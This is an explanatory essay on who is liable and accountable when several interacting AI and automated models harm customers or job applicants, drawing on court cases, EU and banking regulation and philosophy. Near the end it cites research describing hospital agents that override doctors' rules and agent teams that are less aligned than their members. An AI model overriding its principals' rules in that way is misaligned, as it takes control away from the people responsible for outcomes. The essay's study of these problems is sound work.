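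Staged release means giving a change to a small share of machines or customers first and watching for trouble. It works only if somebody checks each stage. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages and still missed a server. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Google tested heavily before an outage of its calendar service, but the tests didn't follow the same path as real use. A short trial is also unlikely to catch a rare fault. If a fault occurs about once a year across a company's fleet, a one-week trial on 1% of the machines has roughly a 1-in-5,000 chance of revealing it.

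Human approval is another common control, but people can't review thousands of actions carefully. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how many errors reviewers catch by slipping known ones into the queue. Most firms have no comparable measurement for their models' interactions.

### Must complex systems fail?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, such as nuclear power plants, will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow thought that these two features call for opposite kinds of management, because unforeseen interactions require people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central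 control. He also argued that extra safety devices can make such systems less safe by adding interactions. AWS's Enactors fit this argument, since AWS ran three copies for safety and the accident could not have happened with only one.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organizations. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Their staff trained constantly, reported small errors and had backups for important tasks. In an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. These organizations seemed to combine improvising with central control, which Perrow considered impossible.

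Leveson objects that a reliable organization isn't necessarily safe either, because everyone at Zeebrugge could make decisions reliably and the ferry still sank. The Berkeley researchers also picked organizations with good records, so their studies don't show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. Few retailers could afford to train their staff as constantly as an aircraft carrier trains its crew.

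Perrow's claim is hard to test because it sets no time by which a system must fail. AWS lists seven major events between August 2019 and October 2025, or slightly more than one a year. A supporter of Perrow could point out that these events keep happening despite excellent engineers and plenty of money. A critic could reply that one a year is few for a company of that size.

His two features are more useful as advice, because a firm can change how tightly its systems are coupled. Calder's models interact in complicated ways, but someone can cancel an order until the supplier ships it. If Calder replaced its weekly orders with an agent that bought stock within seconds and couldn't cancel, it would lose that chance even though its models were no less accurate.

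## Who is liable when the harm comes from several models together?

Some joint failures will get past every test and control, and the people they hurt may sue. The firm is usually liable to them for all its systems. Calder made the sales, employed the packers and ran all four models, so a customer doesn't normally have to prove which model went wrong. Liability is harder to decide when a claim depends on what somebody knew, intended or should have prevented, because each team may have been careful and known only part of what was happening.

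### A chatbot and a web page

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount afterwards. Another page on the same site ruled this out, and the airline refused him the discount.

In 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada. It found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Low, 2024,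 *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was right and another wrong.

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, and Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. But its reasoning suits a firm with many models. If two of the firm's systems contradict each other, the firm is liable, and the customer doesn't have to find the source of the contradiction.

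A California statute on a similar point, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the statute, which Baker Botts (2026) describes as narrow but targeted, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets the defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". Calder's marketing model is neither a person nor an entity, so Calder couldn't reduce its share of the blame by blaming the model, though it could blame a vendor. Calder could also still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its models would do together, which is the more natural excuse for emergent behavior.

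### Two programs at a cryptocurrency exchange

The court case closest to Calder's problem is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. All the programs involved followed fixed rules.

Quoine's Quoter Program read prices on other exchanges and used them to place buy and sell orders on Quoine's exchange. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that it accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, so the existing orders gradually ran out.

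A second Quoine program monitored the accounts of customers who traded with borrowed money. It calculated what closing each customer's position would cost at current prices. If the customer's collateral looked too small, the program closed the position at the best available price, with no limit on what that price could be. By April 19 so few orders remained that the program wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether had too little collateral. It began buying ether with their bitcoin to repay the loans.

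The trading firm B2C2 also used a program, which normally based its prices on other people's orders. Its designer had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. In 13 trades at roughly that price, when the going rate was about 0.04, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

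Quoine's two programs interacted in the same sense as Calder's pricing and marketing models. If the Quoter Program had kept working, nothing would have triggered the second program to close the positions. The shortage of orders would have done far less harm if that second program had not bought at absurd prices.

Neither court had to decide which program was at fault. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so canceling the trades was a breach of contract unless Quoine had a defense. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, listed seven errors and omissions that had exposed Quoine to liability. Besides the passwords, Quoine had no alert for a stopped Quoter Program, no automatic halt for an empty market, no price range for forced trades, and no contract clause letting it reverse abnormal trades. It added such a clause that September.

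### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. A contract can be void if one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until they were over, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge mattered, and at what time.

The trial judge considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the relevant code. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behavior reflected his choices. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed but extended the period to when the contract was made, and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, a firm could discover that its program was profiting from other people's mistakes and leave it running.

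The court then considered whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To have the necessary knowledge, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". The majority also held that Quoine's customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

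One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. Any human trader would have recognized the trades as a fundamental mistake, and B2C2's programmer emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since B2C2 had lost nothing by relying on them and there were no outsiders to protect. The majority thought that people who agree to trade through programs give up the chance to check each trade before it is final. The majority's rule gives certainty to companies that deal with one another's software, but it also means that a firm whose programs fail together may have to honor an obviously absurd result.

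The programmer test would be difficult to apply to Calder. The law firm Kingsley Napley points out that courts will find the test much harder to use when a team wrote the software, or when it isn't clear which part caused the problem. Four teams worked on Calder's models, and none of them knew everything that had happened. Nobody chooses a learned model's specific outputs, either. The trial judge deliberately left AI for later cases.

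### Adding up what different people know

Suppose Calder's pricing model raises the price of the patio heater to $200 at midnight, while the marketing model keeps running an advertisement for $150. The pricing staff know the new price and the marketing staff know the advertised one, but nobody knows that the advertisement is now false. A customer who paid $200 may well be able to recover the difference, but a prosecutor who had to prove that Calder knowingly advertised a false price would have a harder case.

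Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can add together what different employees know and attribute the total to the firm. The leading American case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer withdrew more than that 31 times by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the duty to report them. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Without such a rule, a large firm could avoid its duties by dividing its work so that no one employee knew enough to break the law.

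The offense also had to be willful. The jury could find willfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its obligations, according to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*. Some lawyers therefore read the case narrowly, as one about a bank that preferred not to find out. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an instruction that would have let a jury find guilty knowledge by combining innocent facts held by employees who might never have been in contact. Calder's advertisement fits that description well, so the two rulings point to different results for it.

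Intent is harder to combine across employees than knowledge. What two employees know separately can together show that an advertisement is false, but the pricing team's wish to protect its margin and the marketing team's wish for sales don't add up to a wish to deceive. The doctrine also concerns what employees know, so if both prices sit in databases that nobody reads, there may be no knowledge to combine.

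The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed ways to close this gap. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he borrows the philosophical idea that a notebook can be part of a forgetful person's mind if they rely on it as others rely on memory. A corporation's algorithms could count as part of its mind in the same way. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he proposes treating an algorithm as an employee, for liability purposes, if the corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm from the algorithm wherever it would be liable for the same conduct by a person. Without such a rule, firms could reduce their liability by replacing staff with software.

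The employee proposal works best when one model does something that would be wrong if a person did it. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing, but if four employees or four models all behave properly, there may be no wrongdoing. To hold Calder liable for the false advertisement, a court would have to combine the data behind both models, as the extended-mind proposal might allow. But Calder's databases contain nearly every fact about its business. If all those facts counted as its knowledge, Calder could hardly ever claim ignorance, and offenses that require knowledge would come close to strict liability, which is liability without fault.

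A court could avoid this by counting only facts that Calder should reasonably have connected. But that would be a test of whether Calder had been careless, and a legislature can punish carelessness openly without attributing a mind to software.

### Negligence when every team was careful

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. Causation can still be simple to show when the harm comes from programs interacting. At Quoine, the loss required both the stopped Quoter Program and the unlimited forced purchases, so both were causes. One company owned both programs, so there was no need to divide the blame between them.

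Fault is the harder part. An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness, but perhaps no employee was careless. The claimant would have to argue that the firm itself was careless in running the models without checking their joint effects. American courts sometimes use a test from Judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that skipping a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose a joint check would cost Calder $20,000 a year and prevent a failure that has a 2% chance of happening each year and would do $3 million of damage. The expected damage is $60,000 a year, so Calder should pay for the check. In practice, few firms could estimate *P* for an interaction that has never happened, and nor could most claimants.

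Calder couldn't excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors don't test their models together. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time didn't carry radios, but the court said the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them.

No court appears to have decided whether a firm is negligent if its models each pass their own tests but it never tests them together. The trial judge in Quoine mentioned that one of the customers might have a claim against the exchange, but made no finding. No court appears to have ruled on several hiring models whose small gaps between groups multiply into a large one, either. Connecticut v. Teal concerned a single test whose gap was too large by itself.

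### Rules for one system and rules for the whole operation

Regulators can impose duties before anybody suffers harm. The European Union's AI Act mostly sets these duties for each system separately. If Calder hired staff in Europe, its hiring model would count as high-risk. The provider, whoever developed the system and put it on the market or into use, would have to manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it.

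The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in listed areas, which include employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The original date was August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by European safety laws, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

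Calder's pricing, marketing and forecasting models wouldn't normally be high-risk, so the Act's strictest duties would apply only to the hiring model, even though the other models created the urgent night-shift vacancies that pushed some applicants down its list. The main exception is the European Commission's *Article 72*, which requires providers to monitor a high-risk system while it is in use and, where relevant, analyze its interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this analysis to other devices and software.

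This duty could be useful if Calder built the hiring model itself. If Calder bought it, the vendor would have to do the analysis, probably without knowing that Calder had discounted its heaters. The words "where relevant" also leave a lot open to interpretation. The Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

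The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, instead covers a broker's whole operation. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls over all the orders it sends, whichever program produces them. The controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must manage these controls itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

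The SEC could therefore penalize Knight Capital for inadequate controls without proving that any one program was defective. It also found that the chief executive's 2012 certificate didn't state that Knight's controls complied with the rule. The certificate evidently didn't prevent the loss, so firms still need working limits, but signing one makes it harder for a chief executive to deny responsibility for the controls.

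A rule like this is practical because every order goes out through a single point and has a dollar value. Calder's purchases from suppliers are similar, but the effects of hiring on applicants don't pass through a single point. The nearest equivalent is the overall selection rate in the 1978 hiring guidelines.

### Products that work together

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, deals more directly with interaction between products. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and it treats software as a product. Someone hurt by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anybody was careless. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. It must also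 consider whether the product can keep learning after its sale.

Suppose a company called Calder makes a heater with a program that switches it off when it overheats, and an app that switches heaters on when electricity is cheap. Each works as designed, but the app restarts an overheated heater and causes a fire. Calder could foresee that customers would use the two together, so a court could find the heater defective even though neither program had failed. If another company made the app and both companies were liable, the customer could claim full compensation from either.

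The directive also helps claimants with proof. If a claimant shows that a defect is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect unless the company can rebut it. Courts can presume the causal link in the same way. These presumptions would help a customer who can't reconstruct how two programs interacted.

But the directive covers only injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It doesn't cover an unfair rejection for a job or an excessive price. The Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to claim for other harm from AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. European claimants therefore depend on other laws, such as those on contract, discrimination and negligence, for most of the harm Calder's models could do.

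### When a vendor supplies one of the models

Many firms buy some of their models, so an injured person may have to deal with several companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates, for alleged discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. Workday isn't the employer, but the court accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the employers had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

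On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which let the lead plaintiff notify other applicants aged 40 or over, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). On June 22, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports her reasoning that an agent like Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable too. In the latest ruling, reported on July 6 in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a decision that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

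A May 29, 2026, order about evidence may matter more for harm from several models. The court refused the applicants' requests for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. The test results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, and Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Some of those customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

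Dana, the applicant in the earlier example, would face the same problem at every stage. To show that four ratios of 0.85 multiplied to 0.52, she would need matching records from the advertising platform, the résumé screener, the assessment company and Calder. Each might hold only part of the evidence and have a reason not to share it.

The order also gives firms an incentive to keep bias test results from the engineers who could use them to fix the models. The court kept Workday's tests confidential partly because Workday said their purpose was legal advice and not business use, so a firm that gave its results to engineers might find it harder to keep them out of court. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that opponents can't obtain the results. Calder could deal with this in its contracts by requiring each vendor to supply records that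 Calder can join with its own.

### What directors must oversee

Shareholders can also sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and later cases in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Any damages normally go to the company, so these suits don't compensate customers or workers.

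Shareholders rarely win, because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment. One claim survived an early challenge in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, though ice cream was the company's only business. Managers had dealt with routine food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this didn't amount to oversight by the board.

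Calder's surplus heaters probably wouldn't support a claim against its directors, since Delaware courts have been reluctant to blame directors for ordinary business losses. Unlawful hiring might support one. If the board received a favorable report on each model but none on their joint effect, it would still have a reporting system, so a court would be unlikely to find bad faith. The directors would be in much more danger if they had learned from an audit that the whole hiring process had a selection ratio of 0.61 and had done nothing.

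*In re McDonald's Corporation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to senior managers, but mainly within their own areas. Calder's head of hiring would have to act on warnings about hiring, and its head of pricing would have to act on warnings about prices. Neither would clearly have a duty to discover that a discount on heaters had changed who got a job.

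## Who inside the firm should answer for the combined behavior?

A court can order Calder to compensate a customer without finding out who should have prevented the harm, and Calder's four teams can then carry on as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing on who must pay leaves out accountability. An accountable person has to explain what happened, put it right and bear some of the consequences, and a firm can be fully liable without employing anyone who has to do these things.

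### Many hands and the nearest person

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by what they helped to cause and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

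In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers, describing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three are that people can dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, blame the computer itself, or own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited the four barriers for machine learning.

Suppose Calder's chief executive calls in the four model owners to discuss the second pile of heaters. Each owner met their target. All four helped cause the surplus and nobody forced them to, but none knew what the other three models were doing. By Thompson's standards, that ignorance is a decent excuse unless they should have found out. The excuse is weakest for the owner of the operations model, who could have asked the pricing team for its discount calendar before letting the model treat three weeks of sales as normal.

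Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over an automated system, often the nearest human operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern, drawing on several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

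At Calder this might be a buyer who has to approve large orders. The buyer's screen showed strong sales, low stock and a recommended order of 5,000 heaters, but not the discount. The buyer clicked "approve", so theirs is the only human name on the order. Firing the buyer would not prevent a repeat, because the next one would see the same screen. Citigroup's trader is a harder case, since the trader did type the wrong number and click past the warnings. But somebody else had not set a limit in London on the total value of a basket.

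### Who could have known, and who could have acted?

An accountable person or group needs to be able to find out about a problem, have the power to act on it, and have a reason to use that power. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) has nearly the same test for people who review a bank's models, who need competence, influence and incentives. (The OCC is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States.)

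Calder could make each model's owner answer for its side effects on the other models. Owners know their models best and can change them immediately. But each owner sees only one side of an interaction and has little reason to look for the other. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted that people who use a model seldom challenge results that benefit them. For example, a marketing team selling 900 heaters a week is unlikely to question those sales.

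Joint effects are also hard to divide between teams. With both models running, weekly heater sales rose from 100 to 900. Sales would have stayed at 100 without the pricing model's discount, so the pricing team seems to have caused all 800 extra sales. They would have stopped at 400 without the marketing model, so the marketing team seems to have caused 500. Together the teams would answer for 1,300 extra sales a week, but Calder made only 800 extra sales.

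The Shapley value, a solution from game theory, averages what each model adds over every sequence in which the models could start. The pricing model adds 300 sales if it starts first and 800 if it starts second, for an average of 550. The marketing model adds 0 or 500, for an average of 250. The shares now add up to 800. This is a reasonable way to split a bill, but Calder would need to know what every combination of models would have done. The shares also don't identify who should have stopped the order.

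A central review group would know more than any one team and wouldn't profit from a particular launch. But it usually lacks power, since many such groups can only advise. If Calder blames the group for accidents but not for delays, the group will also hold up harmless changes. The workload grows quickly too. If each of Uber's 5,000 models changed once a month and each review took an hour, the group would need about 30 full-time reviewers.

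One executive could give orders to all four teams, and Calder could judge that executive by the company's total result. But a chief operating officer, for example, might not hear about the heaters until the second delivery arrived. The executive therefore needs a review group to find problems, and the group needs the executive's authority.

The main objection to naming one executive is that it creates a scapegoat. According to NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game*, looking for a single person to blame can hide serious problems and be unfair to that person. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the search for a human scapegoat an instinctive temptation, since nobody can conventionally hold an artificial system responsible for its intentions. Calder could fire the executive, announce that it had dealt with the problem, and leave all four models unchanged.

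But the people in Elish's account had little control. A firm that names an executive in advance can provide a budget, regular information and the power to stop a model. A sensible candidate would refuse the job without them. After an accident, the firm can ask whether the executive took reasonable steps to find and prevent the problem. The objection still holds for an executive who gets the title without the powers. One useful check for real power is whether the executive has ever stopped a profitable model.

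### The organization itself

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organization can itself be morally responsible. They say that to be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. Part of their case rests on votes like the following, in which three Calder managers decide whether to launch a new scheduling model.

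| | Lawful? | Profitable? | Fair to staff? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a committee of managers votes on three questions separately and launches any model that passes all three, it can launch a model that every manager would have rejected. The decision seems to belong to the committee but to none of its members. Firms do something similar when they launch several models because each passed its own test, without anyone judging how the models behave together.

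Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think Pettit concludes too quickly that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. In the vote, somebody chose the procedure, and each manager could have pointed out what result it was going to produce. Similarly, somebody at Calder decided to let four models act on the same stock without asking anyone to watch the total.

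Blaming the organization can also be unfair to people who had no part in the harm. If Calder pays a large fine, for example, it may recover the money by cutting the packers' hours again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* treats such unfairness as central to the debate.

Calder as a company does well on all three requirements. Its records contained everything it needed to know, it could have canceled the order, and it lost money by not doing so. Holding it responsible also gives its managers a reason to organize themselves better. But someone at the company still has to phone the supplier, and holding the company responsible leaves open who that should be.

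### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have the most developed practice. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told them to manage the risk from each model and from all their models together. This aggregate risk included interactions and dependencies between models, and reliance on the same data or assumptions. Developers were supposed to check how a model's results would affect other models that used those results as inputs. Each model had an owner with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance", control staff had authority to restrict models, and one party kept an inventory for the whole bank. Senior managers reported on aggregate risk to the board, which was ultimately responsible.

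On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still counts interactions as part of aggregate risk and recommends clear accountability. However, it no longer describes a model owner or gives control staff the authority to restrict models, and it calls an inventory "common industry practice". Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

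The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI, which they considered too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized them for leaving banks to sort out those concerns alone. The agencies excluded rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, too. That omission is strange for anyone worried about interactions, because the programs that failed together at Knight and Quoine followed fixed rules.

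British supervisors went further in naming people. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its expectations in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 for firms that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA expects aggregate risk to rise with the number of related models and connected data sources. It has since updated the statement, and these details are from the 2023 version.

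Each firm must give a senior manager overall responsibility for how it manages model risk. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which responds to comments on the draft, reports that firms thought the chief risk officer was the most likely choice. The senior manager can delegate tasks but remains accountable, and a firm can name more than one. Naming the chief risk officer doesn't relieve the heads of business units of their own duties. Firms can also apply the rules to complex rule-based programs, and the PRA's examples include trading systems with many interdependent components.

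However, the senior manager answers for the framework, not directly for every result. If the framework worked as written and two models together still harmed customers, the chief risk officer might have done everything the PRA asked.

There seems to be no published evidence that any of these duties reduced failures. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the new American guidance to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, but gives no figures on failures before or after 2011. The PRA planned to examine a sample of firms in the first year of its new policy, but no public results appear to show whether failures fell. Britain's rules on named senior managers had applied to banks since 2016, but six years later Citigroup's London company still had no limit on whole baskets. This one case proves little, since nobody knows how many accidents the rules prevented.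 Researchers could compare firms covered by SS1/23 with other firms, but the covered firms probably use more models, which would make the results hard to interpret.

### Accountability for agents

Agents make it harder to find anyone who could have known about a problem and acted on it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that every system of accountability assumes at least one identifiable party was involved enough and knew enough to answer for an outcome. It then proves, within a formal model of people and agents working together, that this assumption fails once the agents' autonomy passes a threshold. In one example, hospital agents reassign ventilators according to their own forecasts and override the doctors' rules.

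A firm can avoid much of this problem by assigning accountability to a role. Before the hospital knows what the agents will decide, it can name the person who must explain and correct any ventilator decision. If nobody competent will take the job, the hospital has a good reason to give the agents less autonomy.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of whether an agent's owner, the user who triggered it or the organization that deployed it should be responsible. The question is especially difficult when agents trigger one another. Inside one firm, the owner and the user may both work for that organization, so a manager can settle much of the question before launch. The firm then needs records of which agent or person started each action. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) recommends making responsibility traceable in this way, particularly where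 the stakes are high.

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group of agents can behave irresponsibly even if each agent is aligned, meaning that it follows human intentions and values. Like Reid and colleagues, the paper points out that agents can misunderstand one another and spread errors. The outcome can also depend on which agent makes the first proposal. Testing each agent for bias or offensive language would miss harm that comes from several individually good choices.

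Hu and colleagues want developers to check throughout a system's life whether its agents understand one another and whether their joint decisions fit human values. AI moderators would supervise routine work, and people would handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. The researchers also rated ten applications, from software development to financial trading. None had safeguards against attack, and only one, a simulation of a society, got full marks for agreement or for oversight. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the systems predate the agents that firms use now.

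*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* concludes from experiments with teams of agents that "alignment does not compose by default", so agents that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group. Agreement among the agents isn't enough either, because they can agree on something harmful. Even when responsibility belongs to the whole system, a person still needs to answer for it, because a system can't give an apology or back pay to a packer who has lost shifts.

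Some evidence favors a single owner. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Naumov and Tao (2025), who found that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility. In Srinivasan and colleagues' own work, the most reliable remedy also put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety. Those owners were AI agents, so the results are only suggestive about human managers.

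Bank supervisors have published some of the most detailed material on who should answer for agents. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. Under this framework, examiners can consider who monitors an agent and who is accountable for its use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists steps a bank may take: naming accountable executives and an owner for each use, keeping a complete inventory, considering how systems depend on one another, and deciding in advance when to suspend an agent.

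None of this is compulsory. The OCC (2026) also states that the framework does not require aggregating the risks, so examiners may ask who owns each agent without asking who owns their combined effect. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published similar questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026.

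These publications describe what examiners may look for, not what banks do. No large firm appears to have published both who is responsible for the interactions among its agents and a record of incidents.

### Owners for what the models share

Even if every model at Calder has an owner, nobody may be in charge of the heater stock. Calder should also name an owner for each thing that several models affect, such as that stock or the warehouse staff. This takes far fewer people than naming an owner for every pair of models, since even a very large firm might have only a few hundred important stocks, budgets and groups of people.

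To find out what its models share, Calder needs an inventory that includes their effects on the world.

| Model | Owner | Main inputs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Head of pricing | Stock, sales | Prices, sales |
| Marketing | Head of marketing | Sales, advertising costs | Advertising, sales |
| Operations | Head of operations | Sales | Stock, shifts, vacancies |
| Hiring | Head of hiring | Applications, vacancies | Warehouse staff |

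Anything that appears in both of the last two columns is a possible link. For example, the pricing model changes sales, the operations model uses sales to set stock, and the pricing model uses stock to set prices.

Suppose Calder puts a manager called Lena in charge of heater stock and judges her by the season's profit on heaters, including losses on unsold ones. When the operations model places its order, she sees 1,300 heaters in stock and 5,000 on the way, enough for 63 weeks at the ordinary rate of 100 a week. She has authority to hold the order for two days while she calls the pricing and marketing teams. Holding it prevents the surplus if the demand isn't real, and loses Calder at most about 260 sales if it is.

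Lena's decision also affects the 60 night-shift jobs, so the owner of warehouse staffing has to hear about it before applicants give notice to their current employers. If the two owners disagree, an executive has to decide. The same executive should answer for anything that has no owner.

It would help Lena to hear about the discount before it starts. Calder could require notice of any price change above 5%, but ten successive 3% cuts would lower the price of a $200 heater to about $147 without triggering a notice. The PRA warned banks about the same problem with models that recalibrate themselves, where many small changes can add up to a large, untested one. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since the last notice.

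When something goes wrong, or nearly does, all the affected teams should review it together. If each team reviews only its own model, it will probably conclude that the model worked. People will also be less frank if their bonuses depend on the review, so Calder could penalize hiding a problem or failing to fix it, but not reporting one. The PRA expects the accountable senior manager to make sure that remediation plans have clear owners. Calder's first plan might contain a single task, marking discounted sales in the operations model's training data, assigned to one named person with a deadline.
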